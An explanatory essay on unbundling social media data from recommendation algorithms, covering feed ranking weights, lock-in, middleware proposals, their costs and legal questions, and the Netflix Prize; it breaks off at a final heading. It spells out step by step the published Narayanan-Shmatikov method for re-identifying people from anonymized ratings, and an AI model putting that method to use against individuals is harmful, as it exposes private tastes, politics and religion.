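# Separating user data from recommendation algorithms as a remedy for platform lock-in

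## Why user data and ranking come bundled, and how that keeps people on a platform

A large social media platform stores what its users post, whom they follow and what they click on, and it also picks the few dozen posts that each of them will see next. The software that picks the posts is called a recommender system, or recommender. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) each run their own, using data that no outsider holds in full. Users who dislike the selection generally cannot have another company make it instead. They can put up with it or leave, and leaving means giving up their contacts and history. Lock-in means that users would lose so much by leaving that even a better rival does not win them over.

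Many scholars and campaigners, and some lawmakers, want to separate holding user data from ranking content. Outside services would compete to rank and recommend, and users would keep their contacts and history whichever service they chose. How far this could work depends on what a recommender does, which data it needs, and what keeps people on a platform.

### From a pool of posts to a feed

Recommenders differ less from company to company than one might expect. Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy, in a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared the feeds of X, TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Reddit and found the same three stages in all of them: select candidate posts, rank them, assemble a feed. X's version is the easiest to follow, because X (2026) has published code for its "For You" feed along with a description of each step. When someone opens the app, roughly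 this happens:

1. The system looks up which accounts the user follows and fetches the user's recent interaction data, the record of what they liked, replied to, shared and so on.
2. It collects candidate posts. One component supplies recent posts from followed accounts. Another searches everyone else's posts: it represents the user and every post as lists of numbers, and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's.
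3. It adds details such as text, author and video length, then drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.
4. A neural network reads the user's history and estimates, for each remaining post, how likely this user is to like it, reply, repost or click, and also how likely they are to mute the author or report the post.
5. A formula combines those estimates into one score.
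6. The system lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, sorts, keeps the top posts and runs a last check for spam, violence and deleted material.

Most of the posts a platform considers for a feed are never shown. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code that X released in August 2026, reports that of a few thousand candidate posts, 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the feed. To save time, platforms select candidates first and score them afterwards. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that the first step can be quick and crude because it only has to pick posts, not order them. The predictions that need more computing then run on a much smaller set.

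The score itself is a weighted sum:

Score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on this post. Each w is a weight the company sets, positive for actions it wants more of (likes, reposts) and negative for signs of annoyance (blocks, mutes, reports). In Narayanan's reconstruction from company statements and leaked documents, Facebook's 2018 formula for "meaningful social interactions" has the same basic form, plus an adjustment for how close the user is to the poster.

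An example with invented numbers shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose a recommender ranks three posts by predicting only likes, replies and taps on "not interested". A like always has weight 1 and a tap on "not interested" always has weight −5, but the weight on replies changes.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(not interested) | Score with replies at 10 | Score with replies at 2 |
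|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Political argument | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Local news report | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

When replies have a weight of 10, the political argument scores 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.10 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.85 and ranks first, followed by the news report and the photo. Lowering that weight to 2 reverses the order, even though the user, the posts and the predictions stay the same.

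Real weights cover a much wider range. In X's August 2026 code, a like had weight 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234, according to JOPR. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this particular viewer will take that action, and the chance of a report is normally tiny. Some readers missed this and concluded, by dividing 234 by 0.5, that one report cancels 468 likes. The weights also change over time. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a social media thread from December 2026, Peter Mick reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December.

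Companies do not always foresee the effects of their ranking weights. Facebook adopted the 2018 formula to favour posts from friends and family over those from media and brands. Narayanan recounts that in 2019 the company realised viral posts were much more likely than others to contain misinformation and other harmful material. He judges that the change had achieved the opposite of its purpose.

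A score therefore combines forecast probabilities with weights, and an outsider could in principle replace either. Good forecasts take a great deal of data, but anyone can choose weights, because they express a judgement about what a feed is for.

### The data, and who has a claim to it

The forecasts come from looking at how similar users reacted to similar posts, as Narayanan summarises the method, and the best evidence of similarity is behaviour. He calculates that a person who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years, at 20 seconds a video, and skips half the videos they are shown, leaves records on more than half a million videos. X has removed all hand-written rules about which features of a post matter, so its model learns relevance entirely from users' histories.

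The technical reason data and ranking come bundled is that the company that shows the posts also records users' reactions, and it needs those records to make its next predictions. Publishing the code does little to change that. X's release includes a small pre-trained model so that people can run the pipeline, but a rival would still need users' histories to rank as well as X does. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, dismissed an earlier release as a "redacted" version of the algorithm (Engadget, *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

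Platforms also have a commercial reason to keep control of ranking. They sell their users' attention to advertisers, and a company that gave up ranking would give up control over that attention. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy describe how platforms tune their feeds to increase attention, whether as time spent or as clicks. JOPR found that X's software even rearranges posts after ranking so that advertisements sit next to suitable material.

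The data in question come in four kinds, and different people have a claim to each.

| Kind of data | Examples | Who could claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Posts, photos, videos, messages | The author, but also people in the photo or on the other end of the conversation |
| Social graph | Who follows or befriends whom | Both ends of every connection |
| Interaction data | Likes, clicks, skips, viewing time | The user who acted, the platform that made the record, perhaps the author of the post |
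| Inferred traits | Likely interests, age, gender | The user they describe, and the platform that computed them from many people's behaviour |

Hardly any of the data in the table concerns only one user, so it is hard to treat it as that user's property, to be taken to another service without consulting anybody. A message is part of a conversation between at least two people. A friendship is a single entry about two people, and if one of them copies it to a new service, that service learns something about the other, who may have had good reasons for not signing up.

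Inferred traits are the hardest kind of user data to assign to an owner. Some years ago, many Netflix users complained that the service seemed to choose film thumbnails to match their race. Netflix replied that it does not ask for race. Narayanan points out that both could be right, because a system can reconstruct something close to race from viewing history without anyone intending it. The inference is about one viewer, but it could not be made without data on what many others watched. It therefore makes more sense to ask who may see, copy, move or delete a given record than to look for a single owner.

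### What holds people in place

The best-known source of lock-in is the network effect, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *It's time for the European Union to rethink personal social networking* (2024), a policy brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, uses Facebook as an example. People want to upload their holiday photos once and have all their friends see them, so they post where their friends already are. Google+ failed to overtake Facebook despite Google's resources. Bruegel thinks a right to take one's data elsewhere does not help much, because users cannot coordinate a move with all their friends.

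TikTok doesn't fit this account well, since it broke into the market anyway. Bruegel attributes this partly to TikTok's differences from YouTube, the incumbent in video. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy report that TikTok's For You feed doesn't use the social graph, which probably also helped. If a service works without a person's friends, their absence is not much of an obstacle to joining. Network effects should therefore do more to keep people on services like Facebook than on video feeds, where most of the value lies in the recommendations.

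Recommendations also create lock-in through a feedback loop. More users produce more interaction data, more data improve the predictions, and better predictions attract more users. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) analyzes how this loop affects competition, using a mathematical model with two platforms. Each platform commits to a learning algorithm, which discovers how good the available items are by recommending them and observing the results. Each user then picks a platform and stays with it.

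Write R_A(n) for the benefit a user gets from algorithm A when n people use it. Suppose all N users are on the incumbent, which runs a mediocre algorithm A. Anyone who defects to a newcomer with a cleverer algorithm B arrives there alone, and the newcomer has just one person's data to learn from. Nobody gains by leaving as long as

R_A(N) ≥ R_B(1)

for every B that the newcomer might choose. When N is large, that is a low bar. The incumbent only has to do as well with everybody's data as the best possible algorithm would do with one person's, and no newcomer can break in.

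The model captures the value of pooled data but leaves out a lot, including differences in users' tastes and their ability to switch platforms midway. The mechanism still seems real, but sharing data between platforms is only a partial remedy. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that even when the two platforms share all their data, users in some cases get less than they could. Everyone benefits from what platforms learn through experimental recommendations, but each user would rather that others sat through them, so platforms that compete for users experiment too little.

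Finally, people who leave lose their own history. Their photos and old messages may stay behind, and the new service has no profile of them (the interaction data and inferences that a recommender holds about one user). Its first recommendations are therefore poor, which engineers call the cold start problem. The recommendations improve with use. A new service can start from a person's language and location, and Narayanan notes that these details quickly lose importance once the service has data on the person's behaviour. Cold start is plausibly the weakest of the three forces on a short-video app, because every swipe gives the recommender feedback.

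Suppose a user could stay on X but have a different company rank the feed. If that company received the user's profile, there would be no cold start. Network effects would no longer protect X's ranking from competition, because users could switch rankers without leaving their friends behind. Network effects would still protect X itself, which would continue to host the accounts and decide what may appear. A user who wanted to leave X would be as stuck as before.

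It is harder to predict whether separation would break the data loop. A ranking company with a thousand customers can learn only from their reactions, while X can learn from those of all its users. The company could catch up if X handed over interaction data about people who never chose that company, but this would be a serious privacy problem. Alternatively, X could keep making the predictions and let the company set only their weights. The data gap would then no longer matter, but the company would depend on X for every prediction.

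### Four ways to take ranking out of the platform

The least demanding option is data portability, which lets users download their data or have it sent to another service. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter launched a joint portability effort, the Data Transfer Project, in July 2018. In *Potential interventions in social media*, the UK's competition authority thought portability could loosen lock-in at music-streaming services, where a playlist is much of what a user would miss, but expected no significant effect on competition between social networks. Ranking poses a further problem, because an exported file is a snapshot and contains none of the new posts that a recommender would have to rank.

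Live access solves that. The platform offers an API, an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another, and the outside service uses it to fetch fresh posts and rank them. Of the four options, this gives the outside service the most freedom, since it can choose its own candidate posts and weights. It also sends the most data outside the platform, including data about other people. Access lasts only as long as the platform cooperates. The UK government paper records that until December 2018 Facebook apparently shut out developers who wanted to replicate its core functions. Third-party software that ranks, filters or labels a platform's content for users who choose it is usually called middleware. In *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that it also depends on the cooperation of the big platforms. Newer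 networks such as Bluesky are designed to allow outside feeds.

An outsider could also send its algorithm to the platform, which would run it on the data and return only the finished feed, so that no personal records leave. In the simplest version, the outsider supplies only a set of weights. This would probably not be hard to build, because X already keeps prediction and weighting in separate components. However, the platform would have to pay for the computing, and the outsider would have to trust the platform to run the algorithm faithfully.

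Re-ranking on the user's own device requires the least from the platform. Software on a phone or in a browser reorders or hides the posts that have arrived, and the user's data can stay where they are. But the software can only work with the posts the platform has selected. On X, it would have about 35 posts and could not recover any of the thousands that the platform had already discarded.

Live access and running the outsider's algorithm inside the platform are both forms of vertical interoperability, in which outside services work on top of a platform, as apps do on a phone's operating system. Horizontal interoperability connects rival networks, just as email lets people with different providers write to each other. It would let someone leave Facebook for another network and still exchange posts with friends who stayed. This would directly address the network effect, which a separate ranking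 service leaves mostly intact.

Bruegel sees a trade-off between vertical and horizontal interoperability. With vertical interoperability, a newcomer can start cheaply because it doesn't have to build its own network. But the incumbent has more room to disadvantage rivals that run on its system, and someone has to set the price of access. With horizontal interoperability, each company pays for its own infrastructure, and the main danger is that the incumbent treats posts from outside worse than its own.

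## The middleware proposal: outside companies rank the feed

The best-known plan for vertical interoperability comes from a working group on large platforms led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. Stanford University's Program on Democracy and the Internet convened the group in January 2020. In a debate that Hendrix (2021) transcribed in *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy*, Fukuyama recalled that the group began by studying antitrust law but came to think that the worst danger was political, because Google, Facebook and Twitter could amplify or bury political speech on a scale that might decide elections. The *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale* (2020) proposes to weaken that power with middleware.

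### What the Stanford group proposed

Fukuyama laid out the plan in the essay *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy* (2021). Someone opening an account on Facebook or Google would choose a middleware provider, much as people choose a web browser. A coalition of universities might offer a filter that favours reliable sources. Another provider might favour American-made or environmentally responsible products in search results. The platform would still host the accounts and posts.

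The group at first left open how much control the provider would have. The provider might take over the entire interface and leave Facebook as a "dumb pipe" that carries raw data, like a telephone company, or it might only add labels to posts that the platform would still rank. By July 2021 the group had decided that only the lighter version was politically feasible, according to *The Future of Platform Power* (Fukuyama, 2021). This was a considerable retreat, because labels can warn readers about dubious sources but leave ranking to the company that holds the data.

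In either version, platforms would keep removing pornography, graphic violence and incitement to crime, which is expensive and which few small companies could do. Fukuyama did not expect a middleware industry to arise by itself, so he wanted regulation to set the terms of API access and make platforms share revenue. *Radical Proposal* (2021), a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, adds that he and his colleagues favoured a new agency for digital regulation.

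Fukuyama was not sure the plan would work. He preferred it because he thought the alternatives were worse:

- Breaking up Facebook or Google could take a decade or more, and network effects would probably let one of the pieces grow back to the size of the original. Antitrust law also deals with economic harm, which was not his main concern.
- Regulating content would collide with the First Amendment, which protects a great deal of false and hateful speech. American broadcasters once had to present opposing views, but that rule ended in 1987, and Fukuyama thought the country was now too polarised to agree on what counts as balance.
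- Data portability would run into disputes over who owns interaction data, which he considered the most valuable data platforms have. The records also differ from one platform to the next, and it is unclear what a like on Twitter should count for on Pinterest.
- Privacy law might limit future data collection, but Facebook and Google already hold huge stocks of data. New competitors could suffer more than they would.

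The case against a breakup seems strong, given how network effects work, but the case against portability also raises a problem for Fukuyama's own plan. A provider needs the same interaction data to rank a feed well, so it faces the same dispute over who may have that data. Only the labelling version of the plan mostly avoids this problem.

The proposal rested on a concern about the platforms' power over public debate. The working group compared that power to a loaded gun lying on a table, and Fukuyama thought it was unsafe whoever owned the company. The year before Elon Musk bought Twitter, Fukuyama asked people who trusted it under Jack Dorsey, then its chief executive, to imagine a media tycoon in charge.

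Others had already proposed similar ideas. In June 2019 Stephen Wolfram, the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, told a US Senate subcommittee that platforms could let users choose an outside company to do the final step of ranking. Mike Masnick, a technology writer, went further that year in *Protocols, Not Platforms*, proposing to replace closed platforms with open protocols, like those behind email, so that anyone could build an interface or a filter.

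### Later versions

Campaigners have framed the idea in more legal terms. Article 19, a free-expression organisation based in London, wants the largest platforms to unbundle hosting from curation, so that a user could keep a Facebook account while another company chose the posts. People vs Big Tech, a coalition of campaign groups, also calls for this separation. The Stanford group's light version would satisfy neither, because the platform would still do the ranking.

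Chris Riley, a technology policy specialist, approached middleware as an engineering problem. In February 2022 he sent a web standards group a short draft, *Designing standardized pluggable recommender systems*, with a covering email that called it *A thought experiment*. His recommender would sit between the platform and the app on the user's phone, exchanging data with both. Ideally, public APIs would standardise both connections, but Riley considered the connection to the platform the minimum. A user could then switch recommenders as easily as filters in a photo app. The draft is not a complete protocol, because it does not specify which fields a platform must send or in what format. Riley contrasted his idea with bills then before the European Parliament and the US Congress, which would have made platforms offer a choice of recommenders, on the assumption that the platform would run all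 of them.

The concept had widened again by December 2024, when Hogg and colleagues published their paper, with Fukuyama among the contributors. Their middleware could rank posts, moderate them or verify a person's expertise, and users could combine several providers. They thought that platforms might open up because it was profitable, as Apple did when it let outside developers sell iPhone apps, or that users might move to networks that already allowed middleware.

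The most demanding version, *Reimagining Social Media Through Middleware* by the legal scholar Madhavi Singh (2025), describes a marketplace of algorithms that replaces the platform's own. According to ProMarket, a competition policy publication, she thinks that keeping this market from becoming concentrated too requires safeguards such as mandatory API access and structural separation, which would keep platforms out of the recommender business.

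| Version | What outsiders do | What the platform keeps | How outsiders get access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford group, by 2021 | Mainly label political content | Hosting, ranking, nonpolitical moderation | Regulation |
| Article 19, People vs Big Tech | Curate the feed | Hosting | A legal duty to unbundle |
| Riley | Rank, between platform and app | Hosting and data | A technical standard, backed by interoperability laws |
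| Hogg and colleagues | Rank, moderate, assess reputation | Hosting, some central moderation, its own feed as one option | Commercial interest, user demand or law |
| Singh | All ranking | Hosting | Mandatory access, plus a ban on the platform's own recommender |

Daphne Keller, a Stanford legal scholar and former Google lawyer, likes the idea but doubts that it is ready. Her essay *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), published in the same journal issue as Fukuyama's reply, lists four problems: whether outsiders can process the data, how everyone gets paid, who pays for curation, and what happens to the data of users' friends.

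### Processing half a billion posts a day

Hogg and colleagues use an estimate that users post perhaps 500 million items a day on X, or about 5,800 a second. A provider that wanted to replace X's ranking entirely would have to receive and store this stream, and search it in a fraction of a second whenever a customer opened the app. X can search this quickly because it has indices that sort posts in advance by topic, popularity and other attributes. An outsider would have to build its own indices, which Hogg and colleagues consider well beyond the ability of a very small startup.

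In 2021 Fukuyama did not know whether small providers could use AI to filter so much material. For text, the answer now is probably yes. Suppose a post averages 60 tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word) and a small language model reads a million tokens for 10 cents. Then:

500 million posts × 60 tokens = 30 billion tokens a day

30,000 million tokens × $0.10 per million = $3,000 a day, or about $1.1 million a year

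That is a lot for a two-person startup, but not for a company with investors. However, the sum leaves out images and video, and a video platform such as YouTube handles far more data. It also leaves out the interaction data used to personalize predictions.

A few large providers could do the heavy work of collecting and indexing everything, and many small ones could build feeds using those indexes. Bluesky permits this arrangement. A provider could also cover only some accounts or topics.

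A more radical answer is to run the outside provider's algorithm inside the platform. Marshall Van Alstyne, an economist at Boston University, and his co-authors argued in 2021 that users should have an "in situ" (Latin for "in place") data right, which would let them invite such an algorithm in. For a feed, the platform could run the provider's program in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of its own servers, with access to the candidate posts, the user's profile and the platform's indices.

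Hogg and colleagues also favour this approach, and credit Wolfram with an earlier version. It would remove most of a newcomer's startup costs. It might also narrow the data gap between a small provider and a large platform, if the sandbox gave access to predictions based on data from all the platform's users. But the platform would have to run something like a cloud computing service for its own competitors. Hogg and colleagues doubt that any platform would pay for this unless it earned money from the service or was legally required to provide it.

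Riley's draft mentions a cheaper option, in which the outside company only adjusts settings that the platform has chosen to expose, so the platform decides what can vary. If the platform offers a setting for "more news" but none for "less outrage", no outside company can sell "less outrage".

### Who pays

In the 2021 debate, Fukuyama himself asked why hardly anyone sells middleware if people want it, and answered that companies had no economic incentive. His best example of an existing provider was NewsGuard, a browser add-on that rated the credibility of more than 6,000 news sources, and he wasn't sure it would survive in the long run. Another product, Block Party, sold protection from harassment on Twitter by subscription until it lost access to the API.

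A simple example shows what a provider would need. All the figures are invented, apart from the cost of reading posts, which comes from the calculation above. A company that ranks feeds on an X-like platform has these yearly costs:

- $3 million for 15 staff at $200,000 each
- $2 million to receive, read and index the platform's posts, including the $1.1 million for reading
- $1 million to research and label difficult content
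- $2 per user for ranking and customer support

Its fixed costs are therefore $6 million. If its program runs inside the platform instead, the $2 million for handling posts disappears and the cost per user falls to 50 cents, because the platform does the computing. The number of users at which the company breaks even is:

Users = fixed costs ÷ (revenue per user − cost per user)

The platform earns $40 a year per user from advertising.

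| Source of revenue | Revenue per user per year | Break-even, copying the posts | Break-even, running inside the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every user pays $3 a month | $36 | 176,000 users | 113,000 users |
| The platform hands over 10% of its advertising revenue | $4 | 3 million users | 1.1 million users |
| Free service, 3% of users pay $3 a month for extras | $1.08 | Never | 6.9 million users |

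If the company charges for subscriptions and keeps its own copy of the posts, it needs $6 million ÷ ($36 − $2), or about 176,000 customers. That is about one in every 280 users on a platform with 50 million. If it relies on advertising, it needs 6% of users, which may be harder than it sounds, since Hogg and colleagues observe that most people rarely change their default settings. The free service that copies the posts loses 92 cents on every user, so its losses grow as it adds users.

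The last column makes the provider look better off than it would be, because it leaves the computing costs with the platform, which would want to charge for them. Riley expects platforms either to charge wholesale prices that pass their costs on to the provider or to require the provider by contract to show the platform's advertisements.

The Stanford group proposed a law that makes platforms share advertising revenue with middleware providers. This could fund free services, so that people who can't afford to pay could also choose how their feed is ranked. But a percentage of advertising revenue rewards a provider for keeping people scrolling, which is the incentive that middleware should remove. Hogg and colleagues acknowledge that providers might end up competing to offer the most addictive features. A flat payment per user would probably be better, because the provider would earn nothing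 extra from longer sessions. Foundations or universities could also pay for some services, though a grant that covers a prototype may not cover ten years of operation.

So raising enough revenue looks possible for a text network if a few hundred thousand people will pay, but it is a serious obstacle for a service that hopes to reach everybody.

### The cost of judging content

The $1 million for difficult content may be the least realistic number in the example. Keller points out that Facebook employs tens of thousands of people to moderate posts in dozens of languages, and no small provider can match that. If the provider had to spend $10 million on it instead, it would need 441,000 users rather than 176,000 to break even with subscriptions, or 7.5 million rather than 3 million with advertising money.

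Keller's precedent is the Internet Content Rating Association, which in the early 2000s wanted to let people choose outside curators for the web. A parent might have subscribed to a church's blocklist, or blocked most sexual content but allowed health information from Planned Parenthood. But the curators never turned up. The work was hard and thankless, and the project offered them no way to earn money.

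Keller herself suggests that providers share facts but make their own judgments. When a risqué Brazilian pop song goes viral, for example, they could all look up the same translation of the lyrics in a common database, and each could decide whether to promote the song. But facts and judgments are hard to separate, and a database that large platforms fill could spread their opinions to everyone who uses it. Keller compares such a database to the one that platforms share to identify violent extremist material, whose contents outsiders cannot inspect.

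Language models have made part of this work much cheaper since 2021. They can translate the lyrics for less than a cent and can often explain why the colour of a shirt matters in Thai politics. They help less with very new slang. And if every provider uses the same two or three models to interpret posts, Keller's worry about uniform judgment returns in a different form.

The other reply is that providers should leave most moderation to the platforms. In the 2021 debate, Nathalie Maréchal of Ranking Digital Rights, a group that assesses technology companies, distinguished moderation (setting rules and acting on posts that break them) from recommendation. Moderation takes a great deal of specialised human labour, and she thought that a few large organisations under close supervision might do it best. Recommendation relies mostly on software, so competition is more practical. Keller answered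 that the two increasingly overlap, since platforms often demote a post instead of deleting it. She is right, but a provider can still accept the platform's deletions and compete on how it ranks the rest. That keeps its costs manageable, but its feed will lack any political posts the platform deletes by mistake or under pressure.

### Friends' posts

Users can let a provider see their own data, but it is less clear that they can give permission for their friends. Keller's example is a cousin who shares breastfeeding photos with a short list of people on Facebook and also claims, in comments on private posts, that covid vaccines are a hoax. If the provider sees the cousin's posts, a company she never chose has her intimate pictures, much as happened in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. If it doesn't, it cannot label her vaccine claims or rank her posts.

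Fukuyama proposed that middleware providers should not see what a user's friends share privately. This protects the friends' privacy but makes the service much less useful on some networks. Keller cites research in which the average Facebook user had 328 friends, of whom only about 54 posted publicly. A provider limited to public posts would miss about 84% of that user's friends. On Twitter, only about 13% of posts were private, so the same rule would have little effect there.

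Asking every friend for permission would respect everyone's wishes, but if middleware caught on, people would face constant requests from companies they had never heard of. Lawsuits come only after the data have leaked. Facebook could vet the providers, but it would then be policing its own competitors. Hogg and colleagues suggest independent certification, or a small tier of tightly supervised companies that would hold sensitive data on behalf of many lightly supervised rankers.

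In situ processing is the most convincing reply. The outside program runs in a sandbox on Facebook's servers, where it can place the cousin's photos third in the feed without anyone at the provider seeing them. But a provider that never sees the data will struggle to find out why its feed is bad, and it will want to train its program on users' reactions. If training also takes place in the sandbox, somebody has to check that the trained program contains no private details before it leaves. The friends still haven't agreed to let an outsider's software process their posts, although that seems a much smaller intrusion than handing over a copy.

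The proposal is still weak in that it relies on trusting the platform, and Facebook has a strong incentive to make its own feed look better. Regulators could run test accounts on both Facebook's feed and an outside company's and compare the results, but they would need staff who understand recommenders.

### Echo chambers and illegal content

Several critics of the Stanford plan thought it would make political discussion worse. Robert Faris and Joan Donovan, Maréchal, and Dipayan Ghosh and Ramesh Srinivasan all argued in 2021 that middleware would not stem toxic content and might intensify it. Fukuyama largely conceded that there would be demand for partisan middleware. He expected somebody to offer a pro-Trump provider that amplified everything Trump said, and he expected such services to reinforce filter bubbles.

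He defended this by arguing that public policy in a free country should not aim to eliminate lawful speech, but should prevent a few companies from amplifying extreme views to everyone else. He compared conspiracy theories to an infectious disease, and said it was better for infected people to mix with each other than with the general public. The comparison is weaker than he seems to think, because infected people don't get sicker from each other's company, whereas people who hear only their own side may well become more extreme. They also still affect the general public, by voting and talking to their neighbours.

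Still, the objection holds only if many people would choose partisan rankers and those rankers would narrow their feeds more than the platform's ranking already does. If most people never change their default settings, the first condition is doubtful, but middleware would also do little good. Whether feeds would narrow further depends on what providers offer. Existing recommenders already show people more of what they react to, and a provider could instead favour posts that appeal to people on both sides of a political divide, an approach researchers call bridging.

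Hogg and colleagues would measure how well each provider does at bridging. Regulators or standards bodies could then reward good scores, warn users about bad ones and, in extreme cases, exclude a provider. Somebody would have to decide what counts as a good score, and Hogg and colleagues admit that nobody is well suited to decide this for the most controversial questions. If a government set that standard, it would come close to the content regulation that Fukuyama rejected. Warnings seem easier to defend than exclusion.

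Middleware would also reduce the reach of fact-checks, even if nobody chose a partisan feed. A platform can now attach a fact-check to a false post for every reader. With middleware, only customers of providers that use fact-checks would see it, and trust in fact-checkers already differs by party.

The choice of ranking provider should make little difference to the risk from illegal content, as long as the platform hosts the posts. The platform can delete child sexual abuse material from its servers before any ranker receives it, and it has the staff and tools to do so. Hogg and colleagues think the risk is much greater on decentralised networks, where no single company can remove something from every server.

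Harassment is harder to address. A provider can hide a stranger's threats and slurs from the target, but other people may still see them, along with the target's home address if someone has posted it. Only the host can take the material down for everyone, so users still need a common minimum standard even if they can choose their own rankers.

The platform's minimum standard brings back part of the original problem, because the platform can still delete posts and outside rankers cannot show deleted ones. Fukuyama cited reports that platforms had removed posts by critics of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and pro-Palestinian posts about Gaza. He wondered whether platforms should leave such posts up and let middleware label them, but did not settle the question. It is also unclear which posts count as political, since people argue about politics through topics such as sport and face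 masks.

### Can a US law require it?

In 2021 Keller considered compatibility with the First Amendment one of middleware's selling points. Congress can't order platforms to delete lawful misinformation or spread particular messages, and middleware would do neither. The Supreme Court made the constitutional question harder in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

The case concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include the big platforms, challenged both laws. The Court sent both challenges back to the lower courts without a final ruling, partly because the laws might be valid for some services, such as email or direct messages. But a majority of the justices indicated that a company that compiles something like Facebook's news feed exercises editorial judgment, which the Constitution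 protects from undue state interference. The majority did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards set by the company. A platform that ranks purely for engagement might therefore have a weaker claim to this protection, although most large platforms also demote some content under their own policies.

Hogg and colleagues consider the consequences for middleware unsettled. A middleware law would interfere less than the Florida and Texas laws did, because the platform could still offer its own feed under its own rules. Users would decide which posts rank highly by choosing a provider, so the state would not dictate the ranking. The Court has also been fairly open in the past to laws that let individuals control what they receive. But a platform could object that the law forces it to speak by requiring it to advertise rival feeds to its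 users or host posts it would rather delete.

Whether a middleware law survived a legal challenge would depend on what it required. A duty to provide an API for posts that the platform already hosts seems the easiest to defend, since the platform would not have to display anything. A duty to show an outsider's feed inside Facebook's own app is riskier, because readers might think Facebook had chosen the ranking. If the law also stopped platforms from deleting political posts, so that middleware could show them, it would look much more like the Texas law. Some academics think even this could survive if platforms only had to host the posts and could leave them out of their own feeds. Singh's ban on the platform's own recommender is probably the most vulnerable to a legal challenge, because it would forbid the activity that the majority described as protected.

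Congress could reduce the risk by requiring only API access and letting providers show their feeds in separate apps. Facebook would then not have to carry anyone else's ranking. But it could not show advertisements in those apps unless the providers agreed, so the proposal would need a different plan for who pays.

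## Data opened to outsiders and closed again: Netflix, Facebook, Twitter and Spotify

Without a law that requires access, outside services have only the data that platforms choose to offer. Netflix, Facebook, Twitter and Spotify all let outsiders build on their data for some years, then stopped or cut back sharply. They mostly cited privacy or security. Restricting access also tended to benefit them commercially, though Netflix much less than the others.

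### Netflix pays for better predictions

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million to whoever could predict its customers' film ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own software. It published 100,480,507 ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 subscribers, roughly an eighth of its customers, with the date of each rating and with numbers in place of the subscribers' names. Contestants built recommenders from these ratings and used them to predict others that Netflix had kept secret.

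Netflix scored the entries by their root mean squared error. It squared the difference between each predicted and actual rating, averaged the squares and took the square root, so bad misses counted heavily. Its own software had an error of 0.9525 stars. In 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won with 0.8567:

(0.9525 − 0.8567) ÷ 0.9525 = 10.06%

Outsiders with good data could therefore beat the company's own predictions, as supporters of middleware would hope. But it took them almost three years to cut the error by a tenth of a star, and they weren't competing for Netflix's customers. Netflix got the algorithm and decided whether to use it. Its engineers said in 2012 that they had adopted two methods from an earlier stage of the contest but not the full winning system, because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering work.

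### Finding a person in a list of film ratings

The contest's lasting fame comes partly from a privacy failure. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that replacing names with numbers gave subscribers very little protection. Suppose someone wants to find a colleague's record. The method works like this:

1. Collect a few films the colleague has rated, with approximate ratings and dates. Public reviews on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) will do, and so might a chat at work.
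2. Compare this list with every record in the dataset. A record earns points for each film on the list, and more points the closer its rating and date are.
3. Multiply the points for each film by 1 ÷ log(number of subscribers who rated it). A film with 100 ratings then counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000, because far fewer records contain it.
4. Add up the points and measure how far the best record is ahead of the second best. If the lead is no more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores, conclude that there is no match.
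5. Otherwise, take the best record and read off every other rating in it.

The fourth step matters because most Netflix customers were not in the dataset, and a search without it would have matched them to somebody else. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this step by deleting the record they were looking for and running the search again. The algorithm usually reported correctly that the record was missing.

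People's tastes were distinctive enough that the method could single out 99% of the records from eight ratings and their dates, even if two ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of the records, two ratings were enough if the dates were right to within three days. Without dates, the method could still identify 84% of subscribers from six correct ratings out of eight, provided that the films were outside the 500 most popular.

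These percentages come from simulations in which the searcher starts with facts taken from the dataset itself. Narayanan and Shmatikov also tested the method on real IMDb users, but only a few dozen, because IMDb restricted automated collection of its pages. They found two matches, with leads of 28 and 15 standard deviations, while nearly all the other users had leads of 2 or less. Nobody could confirm the two matches, but leads that large are hard to explain by chance. The researchers guessed at one person's politics and religion from strong opinions on *Fahrenheit 9/11* and *Jesus of Nazareth* in that person's private ratings.

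Netflix had told contestants that it had altered some of the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov checked the records of two acquaintances and found that at most 1 of 306 ratings had been changed for one and 5 of 229 for the other. Heavier changes would have protected people better but also obscured the patterns that contestants needed. The same problem arises whenever a platform hands over detailed profiles for ranking, because the unusual choices that make a profile useful also make it recognisable.

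### Why the second contest never happened

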